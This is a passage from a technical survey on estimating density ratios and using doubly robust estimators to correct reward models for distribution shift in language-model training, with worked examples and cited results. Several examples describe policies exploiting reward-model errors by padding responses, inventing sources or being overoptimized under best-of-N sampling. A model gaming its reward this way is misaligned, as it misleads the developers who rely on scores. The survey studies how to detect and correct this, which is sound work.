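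Some systems also generate text without giving its probability. A commercial language model API may return only the text. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, have probabilities that are too complex to calculate. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) therefore trains a network to distinguish the outputs of two such models and derives the density ratio from its predictions.

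### From a classifier to a ratio

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, proposed a method that models neither distribution explicitly. Pool $n_{\text{old}}$ old inputs with $n_{\text{new}}$ new ones and train a classifier to predict which group an input came from. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is

$$P(\text{new} \mid x) = \frac{n_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{n_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{new}}(x) + n_{\text{old}}\,p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

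Dividing this by the probability that the input is old gives the odds, and rearranging gives the density ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{new} \mid x)}$$

The factor in front corrects for the samples' different sizes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 replies from the initial policy in the two-reply example and 250 from the current policy, and each sample contains 200 detailed replies. A detailed reply is equally likely to come from either sample, so its odds are one. Multiplying by 1,000/250 gives the correct ratio of 4. Without the correction, the developer would conclude that the policy had not changed how often it gives detailed replies.

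For preference pairs, the developer can use the classifier to estimate a density ratio for each response separately, then multiply the two ratios. If the prompt distribution has also changed, both ratios include the prompt ratio, so the developer has to divide the product by it once.

The method needs accurate probabilities, not just accurate classification. A classifier that returns 99% where 99.9% is correct puts the input in the right group, but its ratio is about ten times too small. A network can also memorize the old inputs and give all of them odds near zero. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this by splitting the data into parts and weighting each part with a classifier trained on the others.

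*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that logistic regression gives the right ratio if both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. It also proves guarantees for using classifier-based ratios as weights if developers truncate them. Much of the wider theory is less applicable to language models. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of it assumes that the ratio is bounded, or unbounded but known exactly.

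### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods skip the classifier and choose a function $g(x)$ that approximates the ratio as closely as possible. The Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) multiplies the old distribution by $g$ and minimizes the KL divergence from the new distribution to the result. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, give its objective. The part that depends on $g$ reduces to

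$$\max_g\ \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_j \log g(x'_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_i g(x_i) = 1$$

where the $x'_j$ are new inputs and the $x_i$ old ones. The function should be large on new inputs, but the constraint prevents it from being large everywhere.

Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the average squared difference between $g$ and the true ratio $w$ under the old distribution. The true ratio is unknown, but it appears only in a constant and in the term $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,g]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]$. The objective is therefore

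$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g(x)]$$

If $g$ is a weighted sum of fixed features $\psi(x)$ with coefficients $\beta$, the unconstrained version of the method (uLSIF) has a solution in one line, which Lu and colleagues give as

$$\hat\beta = (\hat H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\hat h$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average of $\psi(x)\psi(x)^\top$ over old inputs, $\hat h$ is the average of $\psi(x)$ over new inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. The method replaces negative coefficients with zero. In the two-reply example, with one feature for each kind of reply, $\hat H$ has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and $\hat h$ is (0.2, 0.8). Without a penalty, the coefficients are the true ratios, 0.25 and 4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 0.22 and 2.67, so the penalty reduces the larger ratio more.

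Because these methods fit a function, developers can calculate the same objective on held-out samples and use it to choose the features and the penalty, which they can't do with kernel mean matching.

The relative version, RuLSIF, estimates the bounded weight from the earlier discussion of mixtures. It minimizes

$$\tfrac12\Big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g^2] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g^2]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]$$

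where $\alpha$ is the old distribution's share of the mixture. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the example gives 0.4 and 1.6. Estimating the tamed weight directly has an advantage over estimating the ratio and then flattening it, because, as Lu and colleagues note, a good estimate of a ratio does not necessarily remain good after flattening.

They also propose estimating the weights and training the predictor together. If no loss exceeds $m$, the expected loss $R$ on the new distribution satisfies

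$$\tfrac12 R^2 \le \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g\,\ell]\big)^2 + m^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(g-w)^2\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the predictor's loss on an example. Estimating weights first minimizes the last term alone, whereas the joint method minimizes the whole bound. They tested it on a curve-fitting problem with 150 labelled inputs and a shift of 2.3 nats. The mean squared error was 0.145 without weights, 0.020 with flattened weights, 0.016 with relative weights and 0.013 with the joint method. Noise alone accounts for 0.010. The input in this problem was a single number, so the result shows that estimated weights can work at that divergence, but not that they would work for text.

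### Failure when the samples separate

If a classifier can separate the two samples perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Its odds then approach infinity for new inputs and zero for old ones, although the true ratio is finite everywhere. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with two normal distributions, and the response-length example has the same form.

Suppose the average response length grows from 100 to 500 words while the standard deviation stays at 50. The divergence is 32 nats. The true log ratio is $16x - 48$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words, so logistic regression has exactly the right form. But with 1,000 responses from each policy, there is a 94% chance that every old response is shorter than 300 words and every new one is longer. Any steep enough slope then fits the samples almost perfectly, and the best fit has an infinite slope instead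 of 16. A penalty on large parameters keeps the slope finite, but the estimated slope then depends mainly on the penalty.

More data helps very slowly in this kind of example, because the number of samples needed to see responses on the wrong side of the boundary grows exponentially with the divergence.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls the difficulty of estimating ratios between very different distributions the density-chasm problem. In its experiments, classifiers usually gave good ratios when the KL divergence between the distributions was below about 20 nats, and often very poor ones above that. Classifiers can also fail below this threshold. In one example, two normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth have a divergence of about 13 nats, yet a classifier with a single unknown parameter was far from the correct answer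 after training on 10,000 samples.

Reward-model experiments reach this range. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n policies drifted by up to about 10 nats per response, or 20 nats per pair, and Ackermann and colleagues' summarization policies drifted by tens of nats per response. A classifier trained on samples from the beginning and end of such a run would probably separate them almost perfectly.

### Intermediate distributions

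Rhodes and colleagues divide the problem into smaller ones. They construct a series of distributions $p_1, \dots, p_{m-1}$ between the new distribution $p_0$ and the old one $p_m$, and write the ratio as a product:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)} \times \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} \times \cdots \times \frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

A separate classifier estimates each factor. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so no classifier can separate its two samples perfectly. In the example with the very narrow distribution, this telescoping method gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000. For normal distributions in 320 dimensions, it remained accurate up to 80 nats.

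To produce samples from the intermediate distributions, they blend the numbers in an old input with those in a new one. For discrete data, they take some parts of the input from one sample and the rest from the other, which is why they consider natural language a promising application. But a response that combines half of one answer with half of another may contain an obvious break that a classifier could use to recognize it. Copies of the policy saved at different stages of reinforcement learning would be more natural intermediates, though a developer who has those copies can often calculate the exact ratios between them.

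*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness in telescoping. Each classifier trains on two neighbouring distributions, but telescoping multiplies all the classifiers' ratio estimates for inputs from the two ends of the series. These inputs may be unlike anything in a given classifier's training data, so the estimator itself suffers from covariate shift.

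They replace the series of classifiers with a single one that assigns each input to one of all the distributions at once. If $h_i(x)$ is its score for distribution $i$ and each distribution supplies the same number of samples, the best classifier satisfies

$$\frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_k p_k(x)} = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{h_k(x)}}, \qquad\text{so}\quad \log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)} = h_i(x) - h_j(x)$$

The sums cancel when we divide the equation for $i$ by the equation for $j$. This classifier trains on samples from every distribution, including the two at the ends.

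Choi and colleagues first train a normalizing flow, a network that transforms its input reversibly, to map both samples into one compact region, and then estimate the ratio there. A reversible transformation multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so the ratio doesn't change. They report more accurate ratios on several tasks. However, the transformation also preserves the KL divergence between the distributions, so it cannot make them overlap more.

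Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of normal distributions with known divergences. The table shows the estimates in nats.

| Dimensions | True divergence | Single classifier | Telescoping | Flow features | Multinomial classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 14 | 360 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
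| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 9 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

The multinomial classifier's estimate was closest to the true divergence in every case except the one with 320 dimensions and a true value of 80 nats, where telescoping was slightly closer. The classifier used quadratic functions, which have the right form for normal distributions, but it also did fairly well on distributions with heavier tails. In one such case it estimated 114 nats when the true value was 103.

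These results are still far from giving reliable importance weights. An error of 20 nats in a log ratio changes the weight by a factor of 485 million, and normalizing the weights removes only the part of the error that is the same for every response. The comparison also averages log ratios over samples from the new distribution, while reweighting needs ratios for samples from the old one. Srivastava and colleagues add that their method has no error bound and depends strongly on the choice of intermediate distributions.

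*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (Choi, Meng and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to choose how many intermediate distributions to use by defining a continuous path from one distribution to the other. A network learns how fast the log density of an input changes along the path, and adding up these changes gives the log ratio. The paper's example path blends numerical inputs, which is possible for embeddings of text but not for words.

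### Accurate estimates of highly variable weights

All these methods improve the estimate of the ratio without changing the ratio itself, so the effective share of the data still falls exponentially with response length. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ratios between sequences in several sciences and finds the same problem wherever a ratio is a product over many steps. If token ratios are independent, a mean squared ratio of only 1.01 per token becomes about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, even if the developer knows the ratios exactly.

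For reward models, the effective sample size becomes too small well before classifiers fail to estimate the density ratio. If log ratios are normally distributed, a drift of 3.1 nats per response reduces 278,496 preference pairs to about one effective pair, though a classifier may still estimate the ratio quite well. By the time the drift is large enough to require telescoping, even exact weights would be useless.

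A poor density ratio estimate can hide a low effective sample size. If a classifier estimates the divergence at 22 nats when it is 200, its weights will often be flatter than the correct ones, and the effective sample size will look larger. The weights then correct for less of the shift, by an amount the developer didn't choose. Chen and colleagues put relative ratios in a separate category because they change the quantity to be estimated. Relative ratios are also biased, but the developer introduces this bias deliberately and controls it.

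### Ratios of selected features

Weights based on a few features of a response, such as its length or topic, vary less than weights based on the full text. Let $z$ be the features of an input $x$, and let $v(z)$ be the density ratio of the features. For any function $f$ of the features,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[v(z)f(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)f(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w \mid z]\,f(z)\big]$$

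The first two steps apply the basic density-ratio identity to the features and then to the full input. The last step averages $w$ over all old inputs that share the same features. Since the equation holds for every $f$, the feature ratio must be the conditional average of the full ratio:

$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w \mid z]$$

The variance of any quantity is the variance of its conditional average plus the average variance that remains within each group, so

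$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(w \mid z)\big]$$

Feature weights therefore never vary more than the full weights. Suppose the policy in the two-reply example also learns to begin every reply with a greeting, which the initial policy used in 1% of replies of each kind. The full ratio is 400 for a detailed reply with the greeting, 25 for a brief reply with the greeting and 0 for all others. Its mean square is 325, which gives an effective share of 0.3%. If the only feature is whether the reply is detailed, the ratios are 4 and 0.25 as before, and the effective share is 31%.

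The price is a possible bias. For a reward model with loss $\ell$, the difference between the correctly weighted loss and the feature-weighted one is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[v\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w,\ell \mid z)\big]$$

The bias is zero if, among responses with the same features, the reward model's loss is unrelated to how much more often the current policy produces them than the old policy did. This holds when the features contain everything that affects the labels and the reward model's scores, or when the two policies have the same distribution of responses given the features. In the greeting example, the bias is zero if the greeting affects neither the labels nor the reward model's scores.

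The condition is hardest to meet when the policy exploits the reward model's errors, which is also when it matters most. Reinforcement learning favours responses that the reward model overrates, which links the density ratio to the error. If the features omit the property that the policy exploits, the covariance between the ratio and the error is unlikely to be zero.

### Length and formatting in a text classifier

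A classifier trained on the full text can have the same problem even if nobody selects features, because it relies on whatever separates the samples most easily. Suppose the initial policy uses headings in 5% of its responses and the current policy in 95%. Suppose also that the share of responses with an invented source rises from 1% to 30%, as in an earlier example, and that headings and invented sources are independent under each policy.

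| Response | Initial policy | Current policy | Correct weight | Weight from headings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, invented source | 0.05% | 28.5% | 570 | 19 |
| Headings, no invented source | 4.95% | 66.5% | 13 | 19 |
| No headings, invented source | 0.95% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| No headings, no invented source | 94.05% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A classifier that uses only headings is right 95.0% of the time on equal samples. Detecting every invented source as well would raise this to only 95.3%. Checking sources is also much harder than spotting headings, so a network could easily learn only the heading rule, and nobody could tell from its accuracy that it ignores sources.

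The resulting weights correct for a difference in formatting but reduce the effective sample size to 5.5% of the data. Responses with invented sources still make up 1% of the reweighted data instead of 30%, so the reward model gets no additional training on the responses that the policy exploits.

Removing headings and matching the two samples by length before training would force the classifier to use other differences. This is risky if labellers or the reward model respond to length, because the weights would ignore a shift that matters. Developers can also check whether particular properties are equally common in the reweighted responses and the new ones, but only for properties they have thought of and can measure.

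### One reward model for several advertising policies

The closest large-scale application is in online advertising. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Meta tested on its own traffic. Meta wants to compare several new policies for choosing ads before it shows their choices to users. Its reward model predicts the probability that a user will click on a given ad. The model is trained on data from the existing policy, so its predictions may be wrong for ads that a new policy would choose.

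Exact weights are unavailable because auctions, filters and business rules all influence which advertisement a user finally sees, and the system does not record the probability of each outcome. But the company can run each of the $N$ candidate policies on past users and record what it would have chosen. A classifier then learns to predict whether a combination of user and advertisement came from the existing policy, numbered 0, or from one of the candidates. With equal numbers of examples from each policy, the weight for training the reward model is

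$$\hat w(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{P(j \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)}$$

The method clips large weights and trains one reward model for the equal mixture of all candidates, instead of a separate reward model for each candidate with that candidate's own weights. Using the mixture helps keep variance down, because the mean square of an average of ratios is never larger than the average of their mean squares.

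Malmir and colleagues compared the approaches in 350 simulated trials, each with up to six candidates. They measured how often each approach picked the best candidate and its average percentage error in predicting click rates. Overlap is the effective share of the data under the true ratios.

| Overlap | Best candidate chosen: no weights | One model per candidate | Mixture weights | Error: no weights | One model per candidate | Mixture weights |
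|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 67% | 75% | 81% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 87% | 83% | 91% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 or more | 96% | 90% | 98% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Weighting helped most when overlap was low and slightly increased the error when overlap was high. Limits of 10, 20 and 100 on the weights gave similar errors. A limit of 1, which prevents any example from counting more than usual, removed most of the benefit at low overlap.

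"Low overlap" here is still high for language models. The simulation's target was an effective share of at least 25%, which corresponds to about 0.7 nats if log ratios are normal. The result supports using estimated weights for small shifts, such as those early in policy training, but provides no evidence about shifts of tens of nats. The candidates also existed before the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the next policy depends on the reward model, so a developer could include earlier policies in the mixture but not future ones.

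The test on real traffic was less conclusive. Five candidates and the existing policy each served some users, so their true click rates were known. Across 50 random subsets of the data, the mixture-weighted reward model picked the best candidate 40% of the time, compared with 36% without weights, 24% with separate models and 20% by chance. The 40% and 36% results differ by only two subsets, and the leading candidates were almost tied. The average error fell more clearly, from 14.1% to 11.6%.

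Malmir and colleagues also bound the error in a candidate's estimated value. One term in the bound is the share of the candidate's choices that the existing policy would rarely make, and more data from the existing policy cannot reduce it. They suggest a live test whenever twice the largest such share exceeds the loss the company is willing to risk. This rule is very cautious. In the simulation, the average share was 43% at low overlap, so the rule would call for a live test unless the company would risk a loss of at least 0.86 in click probability. The average loss with mixture weights was 0.0014.

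They then tested what happens when the classifier lacks relevant information, by hiding some or all of the three features that describe each advertisement:

| Advertisement features hidden | Correlation with the true ratios | Estimated effective share | Best candidate chosen | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 59% | 90% | 2.2% |
| One | 0.37 | 69% | 86% | 2.5% |
| Two | 0.24 | 81% | 83% | 3.1% |
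| All three | undefined | 100% | 84% | 3.4% |

As the weights became less accurate, the estimated effective share rose. With all three features hidden, every example had the same weight and the data appeared to overlap perfectly, although the policies were as different as before. The classifier's accuracy also fell, but this could equally have meant that the policies were similar. In the simulation, comparing the estimates with the true ratios showed that the policies still differed. A developer estimating ratios for a reward model usually has no true ratios to compare them with.

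## Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines a reward model's predictions with importance weights to estimate the current policy's average true reward. The estimate approaches the true average as labels accumulate if either the predictions or the weights are correct. This guarantee does not extend to the scores of individual responses, so methods that fit a reward function or train a policy have to adapt the idea. Even for the average, the number of labels required grows quickly with drift.

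### Predictions plus a correction

Suppose labellers grade responses between 0 and 1, and let $q(y)$ be the average grade that a response $y$ would receive. (The formulas omit the prompt to keep them short.) A developer wants to know the current policy's average grade, $V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[q]$, but has grades only for $n$ responses from the initial policy. The current policy can also generate $m$ ungraded responses. The doubly robust estimate is

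$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(y'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(y_i)\,\big(q_i - r(y_i)\big)$$

where the $y'_j$ are the current policy's responses, $q_i$ is the grade of the labelled response $y_i$, and $\hat w$ is the density ratio, either exact or estimated. The first sum is the reward model's average score for the current policy. The second uses the residuals, each a grade minus a score, to estimate how far off that average is. Scores and grades must share a scale, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would need calibration first.

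In the two-reply example, suppose the true reward is 0.6 for brief replies and 0.4 for detailed ones, but the reward model scores them 0.7 and 0.9. The current policy gives detailed replies 80% of the time, so the reward model's average is 0.86 and the true average is 0.44. The residuals are −0.1 for brief replies and −0.5 for detailed ones. Their weighted average over the initial policy's replies is 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 4 × (−0.5) = −0.42. Adding this to 0.86 gives the true average of 0.44.

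To see why either part is enough, treat $r$ and $\hat w$ as fixed and average the estimate over all the samples the developer might have drawn. The density-ratio identity turns the average over new responses into one over old responses:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r - q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\hat w\,(r-q)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(w - \hat w)(r - q)\big]$$

The bias is the average of the error in the weight times the error in the score. It is zero if $\hat w = w$ for every response or if $r = q$ for every response. In either case, if the variances are finite, the estimate converges to $V$ as both samples grow. The argument requires that $r$ and $\hat w$ come from data other than the $n$ grades. A reward model that had memorized those grades would leave residuals, and therefore a correction, near zero.

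Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the formula to survey statistics. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed it in 1976 for estimating population averages from samples, and Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version in 1994. When some people don't answer a survey, those who do correspond to the initial policy's responses.

A developer who can run both policies knows the density ratio exactly, so the estimate is consistent however bad the reward model is. The difficulty is then variance. If the residuals average zero, have standard deviation $s$ and are unrelated to the weights, the standard error of the correction is

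$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}{n}}$$

A better reward model reduces $s$ but not the mean squared weight. With 1,000 grades, $s = 0.2$ and normal log ratios, the standard error is 0.01 at 0.5 nats of drift and 0.14 at 3.1 nats. At 6 nats it is 2.6, more than twice the full range of the grades, which run from 0 to 1.

### A rare kind of response

Suppose the initial policy pads 0.1% of its responses with filler and the current policy pads 50%, a drift of only 2.8 nats. The reward model overrates padded responses by 0.3 and scores all others correctly, so its average for the current policy is 0.15 too high. The developer uses exact weights, which are 500 for a padded response and 0.5 for any other.

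With 1,000 labelled responses, the correction depends entirely on how many of them are padded. Each padded response contributes −0.3 × 500/1,000, or −0.15.

| Padded responses among 1,000 | Chance | Correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| 4 or more | 2% | −0.60 or below | −0.45 or below |

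The remaining errors average zero over many datasets, as expected from the proof. But with 1,000 labels, their root-mean-square size is 0.15, the same as the error of the reward model alone, so the labels do not improve accuracy. This size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, falling to 0.047 with 10,000 labels and 0.015 with 100,000.

When the sample contains no padded response, every residual is zero. A standard error calculated from the residuals is then also zero, so the developer would report a wrong answer as if it were certain. The average weight is again a better warning, since it is only 0.5.

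With two padded responses, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ shrinks the error from −0.15 to −0.05, but it can't help when there are no padded responses. Clipping the weights at 10 nearly removes the correction, because one padded response then lowers the estimate by only 0.003.

### When both parts are somewhat wrong

Suppose the developer has to estimate the weights, and the estimated weight for padded responses is $c$ times its true value. With unlimited data, the bias formula gives a remaining error of $0.15\,(1-c)$. Using half the true weight still halves the error. Using twice the true weight turns an overestimate of 0.15 into an underestimate of 0.15, and any larger weight makes the result worse than the reward model's uncorrected average. A factor of two is an error of 0.69 nats in the log ratio, and classifiers can be off by far more when two policies differ greatly.

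Kang and Schafer simulated this situation. They estimated a population average whose true value was 210 when half of the outcomes were missing, using 1,000 simulated datasets of each size. The analyst saw only transformed versions of the variables that determined the outcomes and which of them were missing, so the obvious models had the wrong form. These models still looked reasonable, and their predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models. The table shows root-mean-square errors.

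| Method | 200 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone, correct model | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| Predictions alone, wrong model | 3.26 | 1.72 |
| Weights alone, correct model | 3.86 | 1.81 |
| Weights alone, wrong model | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust, only the weights correct | 3.28 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust, only the predictions correct | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 |

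The double robustness guarantee held whenever one model was correct. When both were wrong, the estimator did worse than either of its parts alone, and worse than averaging the observed outcomes, which would have been off by about 10. More data increased the error because larger samples more often contained a unit whose estimated chance of being observed was close to zero, which gave it a very large weight. Outliers don't explain all of the error, since the median error with 1,000 units was still 5.32, against 1.15 for the wrong prediction model alone.

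Bang and Robins recommended routine use of doubly robust estimators in 2005 because they give the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer answered that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". Many of the other doubly robust methods they tried beat simple weighting, but none improved on the plain regression predictions. They cautioned that one simulation cannot represent every missing-data problem.

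In one of four published comments on the paper, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007, *Comment*) agree that this simple setting is enough to bring out the main issues. They describe a field divided between a "likelihood-oriented" school, which relies on a model of the outcomes, and a "weighting-based" school, which relies on a model of which outcomes go missing. For language models the exact ratio is often available, so the simulation is mainly a warning about estimated ratios. It also applies to ratios that a developer has clipped or flattened, since these are deliberately inaccurate.

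### Score ranks in place of text probabilities

Best-of-$N$ sampling allows a much simpler ratio. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can sample from a language model through an interface but cannot see any probabilities. The developer has one graded response per prompt and wants to estimate the average grade under best-of-$N$ sampling.

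A response wins if its $N-1$ rivals all score lower. If a share $u$ of the model's responses score lower, this happens with probability $u^{N-1}$, and the response could be any of the $N$ candidates. The density ratio is therefore

$$w_N = N\,u^{N-1}$$

when exact copies of a response are too rare to matter. If they are common, let $F$ be the share of responses that score no higher than this one and $F^-$ the share that score strictly lower. The ratio then becomes $(F^N - (F^-)^N)/(F - F^-)$. For $N = 256$, the highest-scoring response has a weight of 256, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 20, and one at the 90th percentile has a weight below one billionth. No weight can exceed $N$, and the length of the text doesn't matter.

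The developer can estimate ranks by generating $M$ extra responses to each prompt. If $L$ of them score below the graded response and none is a copy of it, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w_N = N\,\binom{L}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N-1}$$

This is $N$ times the share of all possible sets of $N-1$ rivals that the graded response would beat. For $N = 2$ it is $2L/M$. This estimate of the weight is unbiased for any $M$ of at least $N-1$, so the doubly robust estimate is consistent even with a poor reward predictor. The same extra responses can be used for every value of $N$ and to compute the average prediction in the first part of the formula.

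Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models and two reward models as scorers. In each of 500 repetitions, they revealed whether one random response to each of 3,973 problems was correct. They calculated the true accuracy from 512 stored responses per problem. The table shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points for $N = 256$.

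| Scorer and language model | Predictions alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust | Doubly robust 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma 2B | 9.7 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 90% |
| OASST, Llama 3B | 2.9 | 17.9 | 7.9 | 88% |
| OASST, Qwen 4B | 1.8 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 85% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 89% |
| Skywork, Llama 3B | 1.3 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 1.5 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 78% |

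The doubly robust estimates had almost no bias, at most 0.8 points, and were far more precise than those from weighting alone. But they varied so much between repetitions that the predictions alone had a smaller typical error in all six settings. The comparison favoured the predictor, because Schweisthal and colleagues had calibrated it on 3,500 problems of the same kind. With more data, the doubly robust error would shrink, while the predictor's bias would remain. For Llama with the OASST scorer, the two errors would be equal at about 29,000 graded problems.

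The loss of effective data explains the variation. With a single response per problem, every weight is one and all 3,973 problems count fully. Choosing the best of 256 responses cut the effective sample size to about 25, and choosing the best of 512 cut it to about 10. The formula for the mean squared weight of best-of-n sampling predicts effective sample sizes of 31 and 16. For $N = 256$, the effective sample size fell this far even though the divergence was only 4.5 nats and no weight can exceed 256.

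A synthetic experiment in the paper resembles the padding example. Low-quality actions made up 4% of the initial policy's choices, the scorer overrated them by 0.65, and the reward predictor overrated them by 0.4. At $N = 256$, the predictions alone were 0.37 too high on average, while the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.003. But its confidence intervals were wider than those from weighting alone, at 0.46 against 0.38, although at $N = 8$ they had been about half as wide. Best-of-256 mostly chooses the overrated actions, whose true rewards are low, so the residuals there are larger than the rewards and subtracting the predictions adds variance.

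The estimates can still help a developer decide how hard to optimize. For Qwen with the OASST scorer, any $N$ above 1 lowered accuracy, and always using $N = 256$ lowered it by 1.5 points. Choosing the $N$ with the highest doubly robust estimate was harmful in 73% of runs. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose raising $N$ only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero, which reduced harmful choices to 14%. With the better Skywork scorer, neither rule did harm, but the lower-bound rule achieved less of the gain.

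Ranks can replace probabilities only if the density ratio depends on the score alone. The theoretical optimum of the KL-penalized objective has this property, since its ratio is proportional to $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$. A policy partway through reinforcement learning generally does not, because its wording also changes in ways that the score doesn't determine.

### From an average to a reward function

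An estimate of the average can reveal overoptimization, but it doesn't repair the reward model. In the padding example, a perfect estimate would show that scores are 0.15 too high on average. Subtracting 0.15 from every score doesn't change the differences between responses' scores, so the policy would keep padding. To change what the policy learns, the correction has to lower the scores of padded responses relative to the others.

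Reddi, Póczos and Smola (2015), in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction*, adapt the idea to fitting a function. They first train without weights, which gives parameters $\theta_0$, and then estimate the weights. If the effective sample size is much smaller than the actual one, they train again with weights and penalize any movement away from $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat w_i\,L_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

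where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. A very large $\lambda$ returns the unweighted fit, and a $\lambda$ of zero gives ordinary importance weighting. In between, the low-variance unweighted fit serves as a starting point, and the weighted data move it only as far as they outweigh the penalty.

The method is doubly robust in a looser sense than the estimator of an average. If the model is well specified, $\theta_0$ is close to the right answer, and even wrong weights cause no lasting error. If the model is misspecified, correct weights lead to the right fit only if the penalty becomes negligible as the data grow.

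The method's main assumption is that the best parameters for the new distribution are much closer to the unweighted solution than to zero, which an ordinary penalty pulls towards. In the response-length example, this stops being true as the policy drifts. The unweighted line has a slope of +2. When the policy's average response reaches 125 words, the best slope is +1.5, still much closer to +2 than to zero. At 150 words, or 0.5 nats, the best slope is +1, halfway between the two. At 300 words it is −2, and pulling the fit towards the old slope is worse than pulling it towards zero.

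Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 20 standard datasets, selecting the training data so that the effective sample size was less than a third of the actual sample size. The method had a lower error than unweighted training on 18 datasets, compared with 13 for ordinary weighting. The improvement was usually between 2% and 7%, and reached 21% on one dataset where weighting alone gave 18%. They conclude that the method was never worse than unweighted training, although its error was 3% higher on the other two datasets, which is within the margin of error.

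It would be easy to add such a penalty when fine-tuning a reward model. For decision trees, Reddi and colleagues instead train a second tree on the weighted residuals and add its output to the first tree's. A developer could similarly freeze a reward model and train a small network to correct it. Both methods can learn about padding only from padded responses in the labelled data, and in the example there are usually at most two.

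### Kernel weights combined with regression

Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, keep the doubly robust formula but take the weights from kernel mean matching and the predictions from kernel ridge regression. They use part of the labelled data for the weights and the rest for the regression. The weights multiply the residuals instead of the labels themselves, so errors in the weights affect the estimate less.

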